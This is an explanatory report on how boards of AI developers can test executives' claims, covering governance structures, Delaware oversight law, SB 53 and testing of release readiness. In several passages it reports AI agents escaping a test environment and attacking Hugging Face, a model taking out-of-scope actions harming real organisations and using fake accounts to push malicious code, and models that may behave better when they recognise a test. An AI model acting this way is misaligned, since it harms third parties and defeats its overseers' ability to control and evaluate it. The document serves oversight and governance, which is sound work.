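# Management claims an AI company board must be able to test

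## What a board is told and what it means to test it

A board of directors has final authority over a company's management. Usually, shareholders elect the directors, and the directors appoint and can dismiss the chief executive. The board also approves the largest decisions, such as a merger, a sale of shares or a contract worth billions of dollars, and oversees the company's risks. Executives run the work of training models and writing safety policies, while directors decide whether that work may go ahead and whether the executives should keep their jobs.

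At a company that builds advanced AI, these decisions turn on facts that few directors can observe for themselves, and executives supply most of them. A management claim is a statement of fact or forecast by executives on which they want the board to act or to refrain from acting. Five such claims recur in the boardrooms of AI companies:

- A model is ready to release, meaning that the company can safely make it available to people outside.
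- The company followed its safety framework, the written policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it must do when it finds them.
- Competitors are moving so fast that the company cannot afford to wait.
- Safety and commercial goals coincide, so the board never has to give up one for the other.
- Future revenue will cover the computing power that the company is buying.

Management has made versions of several of these claims public. OpenAI's *Our structure* describes a company whose mission and commercial success "advance together". The AI commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets Anthropic's stock-market filing as a claim that the business will lose to its rivals unless it achieves recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds better AI. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic has also committed to spend roughly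 $900 billion, nearly all of it on computing power and infrastructure. Someone had to persuade a board that the company would have the money, including about $70.7 billion due in the twelve months after September 2026.

### Why directors depend on the people they oversee

Most non-executive directors do the job part-time. *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms* (Dina, 2026) reports that OpenAI appointed David Vélez of Nubank and Robin Vince of BNY in July 2026. Each already runs a bank. At Alphabet, Google's parent company, the board and its committees hold quarterly meetings, and a director may sit on up to four public company boards, including Alphabet's (*Notice of 2026 Annual Meeting of Shareholders*, Alphabet, 2026).

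Directors learn what happened between meetings by reading papers that the company's staff wrote. OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) describes how this would work for its Safety and Security Committee (SSC), the board committee that oversees safety and can delay a release. Before major releases, company leadership would brief the committee on safety evaluations (structured tests of what a model can do or how it behaves). The committee would also receive regular technical reports and talk to members of the safety and security teams. This is more information than many boards get, but everyone providing it works for the chief executive.

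A board can receive an incomplete account even if nobody lies. An evaluation may produce hundreds of pages of results, which a team lead cuts to ten, a vice president to one and the chief executive to a sentence at the meeting. Each of them decides what matters, and each may have spent months working towards the launch. A tester may doubt that the evaluation brought out everything the model can do. That doubt is easy to drop at any of these stages because it is hard to explain and doesn't change any of the reported numbers. The law lets directors rely on such papers within limits, so a board can do everything expected of it and still learn only what management believes.

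### Who sits above whom

What directors can do about an unwelcome finding depends on who chose them, which varies a good deal among the main AI companies.

A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, controls OpenAI's business, OpenAI Group PBC. A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' interests with a stated public purpose. The Foundation appoints every member of the PBC's board and can replace them at any time. This power comes from special voting rights rather than majority ownership. When the company restructured in October 2025, the Foundation held 26% of the equity and Microsoft roughly 27%, by OpenAI's figures. The SSC belongs to the Foundation's board, but the two boards have nearly the same members. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical campaign site, counts eleven Foundation directors, nine of whom also sit on the PBC's board. The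 exceptions are Zico Kolter, who chairs the SSC, and Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who joined in September 2026. Both attend the PBC's board as non-voting observers. The chief executive, Sam Altman, is a director of both bodies.

Anthropic is also a PBC and has been publicly listed since November 2026. According to its *Form S-1* (2026), the preliminary prospectus for its share sale, its directors must weigh three things: stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. A Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake, elects four of the seven directors. Shareholders elect the other three in a general vote, and a company owned by the seven co-founders holds 50.1% of that vote. Two of the co-founders sit on the board, chief executive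 Dario Amodei and chairperson Daniela Amodei. The Trust has a majority on paper, but Mowshowitz thinks its control is less secure because, on his reading, the founders and employees together can overrule it.

Google DeepMind has no comparable structure of its own. It is part of Google, which Alphabet owns outright, so the relevant board is Alphabet's. Seven of Alphabet's ten board nominees in 2026 counted as independent, and the board's chair is not the chief executive. Some Alphabet shares carry ten votes each, which leaves the founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin with about 52% of the voting power, according to a shareholder resolution in PRI's *Give Each Share an Equal Vote at Google Inc. (Alphabet Inc.)*. Google's *Progress Report* (2026) assigns the approval of model releases to a Launch Review forum inside Google DeepMind, well below the board. Some Alphabet directors sit with senior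 managers on a separate AGI Futures Council, which advises the board and management on the long-term risks and opportunities of artificial general intelligence.

xAI, the developer of the Grok models, is now inside SpaceX, which went public in June 2026. Elon Musk holds 84% of SpaceX's votes, by the figure in Parekh (2026), in *AI*. SpaceX's *Form S-1* (2026) names him as chief executive, chief technical officer and chairman of the board, and explains that his shares let him choose a majority of the directors and, while he keeps most of the combined vote, the rest as well. The person who makes the largest management claims at SpaceX therefore also selects the people who would test them. A test could still show one of his claims to be false. It is much less clear what the directors would do next.

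### Four kinds of claim

The five claims differ in what they are about, and so in what could show them to be wrong.

The claim that the company followed its safety framework is about the past, so the best evidence is records made at the time. These include the date a required evaluation finished, the release date, and the name of whoever approved any exception. An account written afterwards is weaker evidence because its author already knew which answer was wanted.

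A claim that a model is ready for release is about the model as it is now. Old records help little, because the company may have changed the model since. Somebody has to examine the version that will be released, along with its safeguards (the filters and other measures meant to prevent harm).

A claim that revenue will cover the cost of computing power is a forecast, so nobody can verify it when it is made. Directors can still check how much of the projected revenue comes from signed contracts and how accurate the same executives' earlier forecasts were. They can also decide in advance what figure would mean the plan is off track.

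The evidence for the claim about competitors lies outside the company. Rivals are trying to hide some of it, and what executives know is often second-hand. The claim also includes a prediction about what would happen if the company waited. A rival may well be close to a release, and yet a month's delay might do the company very little harm. Directors need some evidence of what customers and rivals did when a company waited in the past.

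The claim that safety and commercial goals coincide can be about the present or the future. Applied to the decision before the board, it means that the safest option is also the most profitable. Executives usually mean something broader, a forecast that this will remain true. Past decisions in which the two goals conflicted are relevant to both claims.

Other claims split in the same way. "Ready to release" includes a forecast of what millions of users will try to do with the model. Splitting a claim guards against the common mistake of accepting evidence of one kind for a claim of another. If directors ask whether the company followed its safety framework, the model's evaluation scores, however excellent, don't show whether anyone skipped a step.

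### What counts as a test

A check tests a claim only if a good result is likely when the claim is true and unlikely when it is false. Much of what happens in a boardroom looks like testing but does not meet this definition.

Suppose executives tell a board that a model's safeguards will stop it from helping someone make a biological weapon. A director asks whether the team is confident in them. This question is useful if it gets the executives to make a definite statement, but it doesn't check the claim. The head of safety replies that the team has worked on the safeguards for six months and feels very good about them. This is reassurance, which only repeats management's claim more emphatically. The executives then show a slide reporting that the filters block 98% of a set of dangerous requests. This is supporting evidence, and it may be accurate, but the team that built the filters also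 wrote the requests, so weak filters could have scored nearly as well.

The board could test the safeguards by giving skilled outsiders two weeks to get past them, having agreed beforehand on what would count as success. The result would probably distinguish weak safeguards from strong ones. Christiano applied a similar standard to his own company when he joined the Foundation's board. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026), he asked the world to judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results".

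Suppose a director is 70% confident that a claim is true, and management then delivers a favourable report. Suppose also that management would produce such a report 95% of the time if the claim were true. It would still produce one 80% of the time if the claim were false, because the people writing it believe in the project and doubts get lost as the report is prepared. Of 1,000 such claims, 700 would be true. Management would report favourably on 665 of those and on 240 of the 300 false ones, so 665 of the 905 favourable reports, or 73%, would concern true claims. The report should therefore raise the director's confidence by only about three percentage points.

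A check that comes out well 95% of the time if the claim is true, but only 20% of the time if it is false, would pass the same 665 true claims as the report and just 60 false ones. A director who sees a favourable result from this check can be about 92% confident that the claim is true.

| | Management's report | Stronger check |
|---|---|---|
| Favourable result if the claim is true | 95% | 95% |
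| Favourable result if the claim is false | 80% | 20% |
| Confidence after a favourable result (from 70%) | 73% | 92% |
| Confidence after an unfavourable result (from 70%) | 37% | 13% |
| False claims that get through, out of 300 | 240 | 60 |

The percentages are invented, but the rule is general. The director multiplies the starting odds, here 7 to 3, by the first rate divided by the second. That ratio is about 1.2 for the report and 4.75 for the stronger check. About nine favourable reports would raise the director's odds as much as one favourable check, but only if the reports were independent, which papers from a single management team never are. Bad news from management is rare, but it should cut the director's confidence by almost half.

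The second rate, the chance of a good result when the claim is false, matters most. Directors can estimate it roughly by looking back at claims that turned out to be wrong and counting how many came with a favourable paper. Before they look at any evidence, they can also ask what they would expect to see if the claim were false. If they would expect much the same result as if it were true, the evidence cannot help them.

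### Which claims are worth testing

An experienced director might object that a board that tests everything ends up managing the company. It would need its own staff to repeat the executives' work, and decisions would have to wait for the results. Worse, executives who expect every statement to be checked will tell the board less and hedge what they do say. Because the board relies on them for nearly all its information, it could easily lose more from their guardedness than it gains from checking their claims.

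A board cannot test every claim, so it should choose which ones to test. One reason to test a claim is that an error would be grave or impossible to reverse. A company can withdraw a model that runs on its own computers, but it cannot recall a model once it has published the weights, the numbers that make up the trained network. A contract for computing power can bind the company for years. The board can take on trust claims about a product's name or the layout of an office.

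The other feature is that the author gains if the board believes the claim. *OpenAI Report Card* points to a $20 billion contract between OpenAI and the chip company Cerebras, in which Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and the director Adam D'Angelo all held personal equity. A stake like that makes a favourable report more likely whether or not the case for the contract is sound, so the report loses its value as evidence. Executives nearly always benefit from being believed, so a board that used this feature alone would select far too many claims. It is best used to rank claims that are already serious.

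Boards have long had management's financial accounts tested without giving offence. In 2026, for example, Alphabet asked its shareholders to ratify Ernst & Young as its independent auditor. Finance chiefs don't take the audit as an accusation, because it happens every year whoever holds the job. Tests of safety claims would do less damage to trust between the board and management if they also followed a fixed schedule, rather than coming after a dispute.

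A board can choose which claims to test only from those that reach it. Google's forum approves releases inside Google DeepMind, so a claim that a model is ready can be made, examined and accepted without going to Alphabet's directors. Unless a board settles in advance which decisions must come to it, the executives who make the claims also decide which ones it can test.

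## When directors may legally rely on management

Shareholders may sue directors who trusted a management claim that turned out to be false. For most large AI companies, Delaware law decides whether those directors have a defence. According to Stanford Law School's *The Ungovernable Machine*, nearly all the companies closest to building self-improving AI are Delaware corporations. SpaceX, which moved its legal home to Texas in 2024, is an exception. Delaware gives directors a broad right to rely on what executives tell them, and courts withdraw it in only a few circumstances.

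### What section 141(e) protects

Under section 141(e) of Delaware's General Corporation Law (*§ 141. Board of directors*), directors are "fully protected" when they rely in good faith on the company's records, or on information and opinions from its officers, employees and board committees. They may also rely on anyone else, such as an outside expert, if they reasonably believe the matter falls within that person's competence and the person was selected with reasonable care on the company's behalf. The section also applies by default to corporations without shareholders, so it covers a nonprofit board like the OpenAI Foundation's.

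*Experts and the Defense of Reliance in Delaware Corporate Law* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) calls good faith "the most important but also the trickiest requirement". A director who honestly believes a bad report is generally protected, but a director who votes on it while suspecting it is wrong is not relying in good faith.

The competence condition limits what directors may rely on each expert for. A laboratory that measures how much a model knows about viruses may not know whether a skilled attacker could get past the model's filters, so its report protects directors only on the first point. The selection condition lets management choose the expert if it takes reasonable care, and the statute does not require the expert to be independent.

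As worded, the section applies both of these conditions to outsiders. When the source is one of the company's own executives, it requires only good faith. If an executive presents a summary written by the company's own AI model, the protection probably still applies because the executive is the one presenting it, though the statute does not address this case.

The law is this generous to directors because boards often have to rely on specialists. As Uebler (2010) explained, questions such as what a company is worth have no certain answer, and few directors could work one out alone.

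*Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985) is the classic case in which relying on management did not protect directors. The directors of Trans Union, a company that leased railway cars, approved its sale for $55 a share at a two-hour meeting in 1980. Chief executive Jerome Van Gorkom spoke for 20 minutes. He had suggested the price to the buyer himself, nobody had valued the company, and the directors had not seen the merger agreement in advance. When shareholders sued, the directors argued that section 141(e) protected them. The Delaware Supreme Court rejected this defense because Van Gorkom knew too little about the agreement for his talk to count as a report on it, and the directors had not asked him how he arrived at the price. The court found them grossly negligent.

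A board would have to be very careless to repeat that mistake, and even then its directors might not have to pay, because Delaware has let companies exempt directors from damages for carelessness since 1986. The exemption does not cover disloyalty or bad faith, so later suits over failed oversight have had to allege one or the other.

### The duty to keep watch

Section 141(e) deals with information that reaches the board, while a second line of cases covers information that never arrives or that directors ignore. That line began with *Caremark* (1996), in which Delaware's Court of Chancery held that directors must try in good faith to set up a system for monitoring legal compliance. Harvard University's *The Caremark Rule and Board Level AI Risk Management* describes this requirement as an extension of the duty of loyalty.

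The state's Supreme Court confirmed the rule in *Stone v. Ritter* (2006) and held that directors break it if they completely fail to set up any reporting system, or if they set one up and then consciously fail to monitor it, for instance by ignoring a red flag (a sign of trouble that has reached them). In both cases they must have known they were not doing their duty, which is a more serious fault than gross negligence.

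In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), shareholders sued the directors of Blue Bell Creameries after the company sold large quantities of ice cream contaminated with listeria, a dangerous bacterium. The directors had left food safety to management and had no process of their own for hearing about it. The Delaware Supreme Court allowed the suit to proceed because food safety was "mission critical" to a company that sold only ice cream. Executives' ordinary reports about the business did not substitute for a board process for monitoring food safety.

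Having a committee is not enough either. According to Stanford Law School's account of *Hughes v. Hu* (2020), the audit committee of a vehicle-parts maker failed to act on years of warnings from auditors. The court did not accept the outward signs of oversight as a defence.

In a 2023 case about McDonald's, the Court of Chancery held that officers have their own duty to watch for trouble within their areas of responsibility and report red flags to the board. A head of safety who keeps a failed evaluation from the directors may therefore be breaking the law even if the directors are not.

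### A drug trial that turned on one definition

The case most like a dispute over an AI evaluation concerns a cancer drug. Clovis Oncology had no products on the market and relied on investors' money. Its best hope was rociletinib, or Roci, a lung cancer drug in a market worth an estimated $3 billion a year. AstraZeneca was racing to win approval for a competing drug, Tagrisso.

Clovis was testing Roci under a standard protocol called RECIST. The main measure was the objective response rate, the percentage of patients whose tumours shrank by a meaningful amount. According to the shareholders, RECIST counted a response only if a later scan confirmed it, because a single scan can mislead. Management also counted unconfirmed responses. Judge Slights's opinion in *In re Clovis Oncology, Inc. Derivative Litigation* (2019) describes what the company was publishing and what its directors were reading.

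| Date | Published response rate | What the directors or executives had |
|---|---|---|
| June to August 2014 | 58% | Directors heard that 58% would improve with "second and third scans", and later that only 80% of unconfirmed responses become confirmed |
| September to December 2014 | 67% | Directors saw a mixed rate of 63% beside a confirmed 70% for Tagrisso, a slide marked "Unconfirmed", and a forecast of under 60%, possibly under 50% |
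| April 2015 | 59%, in a medical journal | Directors saw rates from 37.1% to 53.3% for different groups of patients |
| July 2015 | 60%, in a share prospectus that every director signed | Executives had received a final rate of 42% a week earlier |
| October to November 2015 | 60% | Directors saw 46%, labelled "(Unconf + Conf)", beside a "Confirmed" rate for Tagrisso |

Clovis raised $287 million from investors in September 2014 and more than $316 million in July 2015. When the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asked for more data, Clovis gave it a confirmed rate between 28% and 34%. Clovis published that figure on November 16, 2015, and its shares immediately fell 70%. It withdrew its application for approval the following May. It later settled one investors' suit for $142 million, and the company and two executives paid penalties to the securities regulator.

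The directors argued that the confirmation rule was a technical detail, and that nothing showed they had understood it. They needed to know only three fairly simple things: that the trial followed RECIST, that RECIST and the FDA counted only confirmed responses, and that the published figures included unconfirmed ones. Slights thought it reasonable to infer that they did know. Several had run drug companies, and one was a Harvard professor of medicine who had led many clinical trials. The directors had also used the response rate to raise money. He thought the slides, which carried the labels, should at least have "prompted questions" from the board.

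It would have been enough for the directors to ask what the rate was when counting only confirmed responses. They could also have made a rough estimate themselves. If none of the responses behind the 58% figure had been confirmed in 2014, and 80% of such responses were later confirmed, the rate would fall to about 46%. The securities regulator later put the confirmed rate behind the figures from that period at only 40%.

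The shareholders' first theory, that the board had no reporting system, looked hopeless because a committee was responsible for compliance with FDA rules and the whole board reviewed the trial at every meeting. Their second theory, that the directors ignored red flags, succeeded on the evidence of the detailed board papers. Slights also refused to let the directors use section 141(e) at that stage. He wrote that relying on management's account of the response rate would have been unreasonable, given the slides and the pressure to keep up with Tagrisso.

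Slights was deciding whether to dismiss the suit, so he had to assume that the shareholders' account was true, and he did not find that the directors had done anything wrong. Clovis argued that the FDA accepted unconfirmed responses as interim results, and Slights left that dispute for later. Even so, Potter Anderson's *In re Clovis Oncology, Inc. Derivative Litigation* (2019) identifies the suit as the first of its kind to survive a motion to dismiss after *Marchand*.

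An AI company's board papers could easily contain a similar mismatch. For example, the safety framework might require tests on the finished model, while a footnote to the results reads "earlier version". After *Clovis*, directors who see that footnote should not assume they can ignore it because it is technical.

### Whether the duty reaches AI safety frameworks

Slights distinguished business risk, where courts largely leave directors alone, from compliance with the law, where courts are stricter. Until recently, an AI company's safety framework fell under business risk because it was a voluntary promise, and breaking it was not in itself illegal.

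California's SB 53, passed in 2025, changed this for the largest developers. It applies in full to companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must write, publish, implement and comply with a safety framework, as JD Supra's *California SB 53* explains. A company can face a civil penalty for failing to follow its own framework, according to an analysis prepared for the California Legislature. It must also send the state assessments of catastrophic risk from its internal use of models, by default every three months.

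SB 53 also covers management's statements, forbidding materially false or misleading ones about catastrophic risk or compliance with the framework, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). DLA Piper (2025) notes an exception for statements that were made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances. An executive's public claim that the company followed its framework can therefore have legal consequences.

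Delaware courts expect a board to monitor compliance with the laws most central to the business, and SB 53 has made compliance with the safety framework a legal requirement. Directors who knowingly ignore signs that the company is breaking its framework would therefore arguably be breaching their own duty.

Legal writers have made versions of this argument. A Stanford Law School piece applies it to companies building self-improving AI and concludes that, for the most capable developers, SB 53 and *Caremark* "govern the same board". Abrams (2025), writing about insurance for directors, expects plaintiffs to use published frameworks as evidence when an incident reveals a gap between what a company disclosed and what its board knew. No court has accepted the argument, and the Stanford author knew of no lawsuit that had used it. Extending it to every promise in a safety framework is an inference.

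The claim that courts are stricter about legal compliance is well supported, since Slights cites earlier decisions to the same effect. The claim that SB 53 creates a legal duty is also sound, but the company decides what that duty contains. If its framework commits it to finish a named test before release, a violation is easy to commit and easy to detect, whereas a promise of "appropriate" testing is hard to violate. The law may therefore encourage companies to write vaguer frameworks, which would leave directors with less to enforce.

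It is much less certain that a court would call the framework mission critical. Clovis could not sell its drug without FDA approval, so breaking the trial protocol threatened the whole company. SB 53 does not require a regulator to approve a model. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, and McGuireWoods (2025) gives the maximum penalty as $1 million per violation, a trivial sum for companies of this size. But the law defines catastrophic risk as a single incident causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. A judge who considered the safety of Blue Bell's ice cream central to its business would be unlikely to treat harm on that scale as a side issue. The Court of Chancery has also shown some willingness to adapt. In a 2021 case that Fenwick's *AI in the Boardroom* quotes, it wrote that corporate governance "must evolve" as the law on cybersecurity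 develops.

Proving what directors knew would be the hardest part. A breach by the company does not by itself show that the board acted in bad faith, and Stanford's author warns that a missed report under SB 53 would be only one fact among many. He writes that a board has a governance problem if its lawyers never told it about the law, and a bad-faith problem if they did and it took no action.

### What the 2026 lawsuits add

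California sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026, after the company's AI agents broke out of a test environment in July and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses OpenAI of failing to follow its internal policies and of ignoring or missing signs that agents had escaped. The state also alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times in testing. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the company had publicly disclosed 27 such incidents. OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the suit singles out one company for a problem that every major laboratory has found, according to Boone's *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*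 (2026).

The state is suing the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC, but no individual directors, for unfair business practices and public nuisance rather than breach of a director's duty. It may win without showing that the board knew anything. A shareholder who sued would have to establish which of the 80 incidents the directors heard about and what they did next.

The complaint matters more for the future, because OpenAI's directors now have a detailed public accusation from a state's chief law officer. In a 2020 case about the drug distributor AmerisourceBergen, the red flags that the board allegedly ignored included a subpoena from the US Justice Department. If OpenAI's directors accept executives' assurances that testing is under control without checking, they will find it harder to argue later that they had no warning. The same may apply to the disputed allegation, reported by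 Fortune (2026), that OpenAI broke SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex.

In June 2026 Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI and Sam Altman over harm allegedly caused by ChatGPT, asking the court to hold Altman personally liable. The claim concerns his conduct as founder and chief executive, so the other directors can infer little from it about their own liability. They are not normally liable for a company's violations unless they took part or completely neglected their supervisory duties, according to Chambers' *Corporate Governance 2026* (2026).

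### Why directors usually win

Judges have repeatedly said that failed oversight is possibly the hardest theory in corporate law to win on. This is partly because the shareholders sue on the company's behalf, and the board normally decides whether a company sues. The shareholders must therefore show, with specific facts and usually before they can question a witness, that the directors could not judge the matter impartially. In *Clovis*, the shareholders did this after using their right to inspect company records, which gave them about 3,000 pages. The OpenAI Foundation has no shareholders, so state attorneys general are mainly responsible for enforcing its directors' duties.

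Courts are also reluctant to punish directors for bad business decisions. After Citigroup lost heavily on US mortgages, its shareholders argued that the directors had missed clear warnings. The Court of Chancery dismissed that claim in 2009, reasoning that directors would stop taking worthwhile risks if they had to pay for decisions that turned out badly. An AI company's position is closer to that of SolarWinds, whose software hackers used in 2020 to enter the networks of thousands of customers. SolarWinds shareholders lost as well, because they could not plead specific facts that showed bad faith.

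According to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Corporate Oversight in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), AI has not changed the legal standard, and directors are still liable for bad faith but not for imperfect outcomes. On this view, AI does change the evidence of good faith, because automated systems increasingly determine which risks people in a company see.

The law therefore applies differently to the five management claims. The claim that the company followed its safety framework comes closest to *Clovis*, since it concerns a legal obligation and can be checked against records. The claim that a model is ready for release raises the same issue when SB 53 or the framework requires an assessment before release. Forecasts about revenue and rivals are business judgments, which *Citigroup* protects however much money or danger is involved. The claim that safety and profit coincide is mostly a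 business judgment too, although a special rule requires OpenAI's directors to consider only the mission on safety matters.

Share sales are the main exception to this leniency. Under federal securities law, directors who sign a false prospectus generally need to show that they investigated reasonably to avoid liability, except for parts that rest on an expert's authority, such as audited accounts. The 2026 share sales therefore gave the boards of Anthropic and SpaceX a stronger legal reason than usual to check what management wrote.

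Outside such cases, section 141(e) protects directors who honestly rely on a management report, even if management would have written an equally favourable report had the claim been false. A director who relied on the favourable report in the earlier example would normally be fully protected, even though it raised their confidence only from 70% to 73%.

The law can make directors wary of learning more. The Clovis board was exposed because its slides were detailed and correctly labelled, so a cautious lawyer might conclude that vaguer slides are safer. *Marchand* limits this tactic, because a board that arranges to hear nothing about a critical risk can be liable for having no system to monitor it. But a board can still remain safe from suit if it receives regular summaries and notices nothing alarming in them. Directors who want to know whether a claim is true have to ask for more than the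 law requires, and then act on what they find.

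## The claim that a model is ready to release

When executives tell the board that a model is ready, they may mean only that it passed the company's tests or behaves better than the model it will replace. Both can be true of a model that the company should not release.

"Passed our tests" covers only the tests the company chose. If those tests leave out a danger, no model can fail because of it. "Better than the last model" doesn't establish that either model is good enough. If a new model gives dangerous answers half as often as the old one but receives three times as many requests, it will give 50% more dangerous answers in total. A more capable model can also do more damage each time it fails.

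For a board's purposes, a model is ready only if five separate statements hold.

| What must be true | Evidence to ask for | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| The company measured the model's dangerous capabilities | An account of how hard testers tried to get the model's best performance | An outside team gets much more out of the model within a week or two |
| The version tested is the version that will ship | Matching identifiers for the two, and a dated list of every change since the tests | A later round of training, a new tool or a changed filter that nobody retested |
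| The safeguards work against determined users | Results from skilled attackers whom the safeguard team did not choose | A method that gets past the safeguards again and again |
| The remaining risk is acceptable by a standard fixed beforehand | The written standard, dated earlier than the results | Nobody can name a result that would have stopped the release |
| The company can detect trouble and withdraw the model | Timings from a surprise drill | Staff miss a planted incident, or nobody on duty may switch the model off |

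How much each statement matters depends on the model. A model that knows nothing useful about biological weapons needs no filter against questions on them, so the case for releasing it can depend mostly on the measurement of its low capability, which then has to be right.

### What the model can do, and which model it is

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compared safety policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. The policies call for evaluations that bring out a model's full capabilities. This is difficult because a score depends on the tools, instructions and number of attempts testers allow, so a low score may come from a weak model or a weak test. Directors can ask how many days the testers had, whether the model had the tools a real attacker would give it, and which planned tests the team dropped.

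Companies often cut the time spent on safety testing. In 2025 The Decoder noted reports that OpenAI had greatly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. Johannes Heidecke, who led the company's preparedness work, said automation had helped it strike "a good balance". He may have been right, and a board could check by counting the problems that testers found only in the later weeks of the older, longer reviews.

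A test also stops showing how much more capable the latest model is once every new model scores near the maximum. By August 2026, Anthropic's best task-based tests of whether its models could automate research had saturated in this way, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

The second statement needs checking because developers often continue training a model after the main tests, or connect it to new tools. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* explains that OpenAI must revise its safety reports if further training changes a model's capabilities or a new integration increases the risk. A board can apply the same rule to its own papers by asking, for each change, who decided that no new test was necessary.

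Safeguards are part of the version too. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the hacking skills of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic puts on generally released models. That is a sensible way to measure capability, but it doesn't test the version customers would get.

The opposite mistake is to assume that a safeguard works because somebody installed it. Anthropic disclosed in August that one of its classifiers, which detect dangerous requests, had a gap lasting eleven months. As ai.rud.is recounts, the company had not noticed the gap and had to revise an earlier assessment of chemical and biological risk. During those months, an executive could have honestly assured the board that the filter was in place. A better check is to send known dangerous requests to the live product every day and count how many get through.

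### How little a clean result proves

Suppose testers send 3,000 dangerous requests and the safeguards stop every one. The true failure rate could be zero, or just too low to show up in 3,000 requests. If the safeguards fail with probability p on each request, the chance of seeing no failures in n requests is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives the highest failure rate consistent with a clean run at 95% confidence. For 3,000 requests, that rate is about 0.1%, because 0.999^3000 is roughly 0.05.

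Statisticians use a shortcut called the rule of three, which divides 3 by the number of clean trials. If users later send 10 million risky requests, the results look like this.

| Clean trials | Highest failure rate left open | Failures in 10 million risky requests |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 100,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1,000 |
| 30 million | 0.00001% | 1 |

The last column is an upper limit, not a forecast. The real number may be far smaller, but the test provides no evidence that it is. Safeguards that would fail 1,000 times in 10 million requests have a 74% chance of passing 3,000 trials without a failure, so a clean result does little to distinguish them from perfect safeguards. Whether 1,000 failures would matter depends on the harm. A company could tolerate 1,000 rude answers, but hardly 1,000 usable pieces of advice on making a weapon.

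Small tests are more likely to miss a problem. AISI ran its hacking challenge 43 times, and in nine of those runs Mythos 5 took actions that were outside the scope of the test and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). At that rate, about one run in five, AISI would have had roughly a one in ten chance of seeing no such actions if it had stopped after ten runs.

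Directors should also ask how many rounds of testing came before the clean one, because they can't tell from the final round alone. Safeguards with a 0.1% failure rate have only a 5% chance of passing all 3,000 trials in a round. If the team runs ten rounds, with new requests each time and no real improvement in between, the chance that at least one is clean rises to 40%.

### Why real use differs from the test

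The calculation assumes that the trials are independent and that they represent what users will do. Testers often break the first assumption by taking 30 ideas for an attack and rewording each one 100 times. If the rewordings of an idea tend to succeed or fail together, the test has closer to 30 independent trials than 3,000. Even if every attack fails, the model's failure rate on new ideas could then be almost 10%.

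Attackers break the second assumption because they don't choose requests at random. They search for a weak point, keep what works and pass it on. Even at a fixed failure rate of 0.1%, someone who tries 1,000 times has a 63% chance of getting through at least once. After that, the same method may work nearly every time for anyone who has a copy of it, and the board can learn very little from the average failure rate measured before release.

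It is more useful for the board to know how much skilled work it takes to get past a model's safeguards, and whether the company would notice someone trying. The board should not demand perfection, because an executive could reasonably object that a determined attacker will beat any safeguard eventually, so no model would pass. A fairer standard is a two-week attack by skilled outsiders, as in the earlier example, because the safeguards have to survive only a fixed effort, such as four people working on one named harm. If the attackers fail, the board knows only that breaking the safeguards takes more work than that team could do in two weeks.

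A model can also make a test unrepresentative, because it may recognise the test and behave differently. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that newer Anthropic models behaved better than Mythos 5 when tested again, but that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains this. METR (2026) had raised the same problem in March about assessments of an earlier model. More trials don't help, since a model that recognises one test will probably recognise 3,000 of the same kind. Tests that closely resemble ordinary work are harder to recognise. OpenAI, for instance, recreates real sessions from its staff's use of a coding tool to see how a new model would act in them.

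### A standard fixed before the results

After months of work on a launch, a team that gets a slightly bad result can nearly always find a reason why it doesn't matter. The usual remedy is to decide in advance which result would stop the release. In 2023 the UK government recommended doing this and being prepared to pause development or deployment if the agreed protections were not in place.

But a fixed standard can go out of date. In August 2026 OpenAI called its original framework, most of it written in December 2023, obsolete for systems that can hack on their own, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*. It would be foolish to hold a company to rules that its own experts no longer believe in. Boards can allow changes but insist that management make them before the results come in. If management wants to change the standard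 afterwards, directors should ask what the decision would be under each version. If the model fails the old standard but passes the new one, its release depends on the change of standard, and the board should decide openly whether to make that change.

A model can also cross a threshold while the overall risk still looks acceptable. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. Directors need to know in advance whether crossing such a threshold requires action or only another discussion.

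### Detecting trouble and withdrawing the model

OpenAI has published timings from an incident on September 20, 2026, in which an agent in training gained limited access to the internet. The monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes and a person began to look into it three minutes later, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). It still took two and a half hours to stop the job because deciding what to do was slow.

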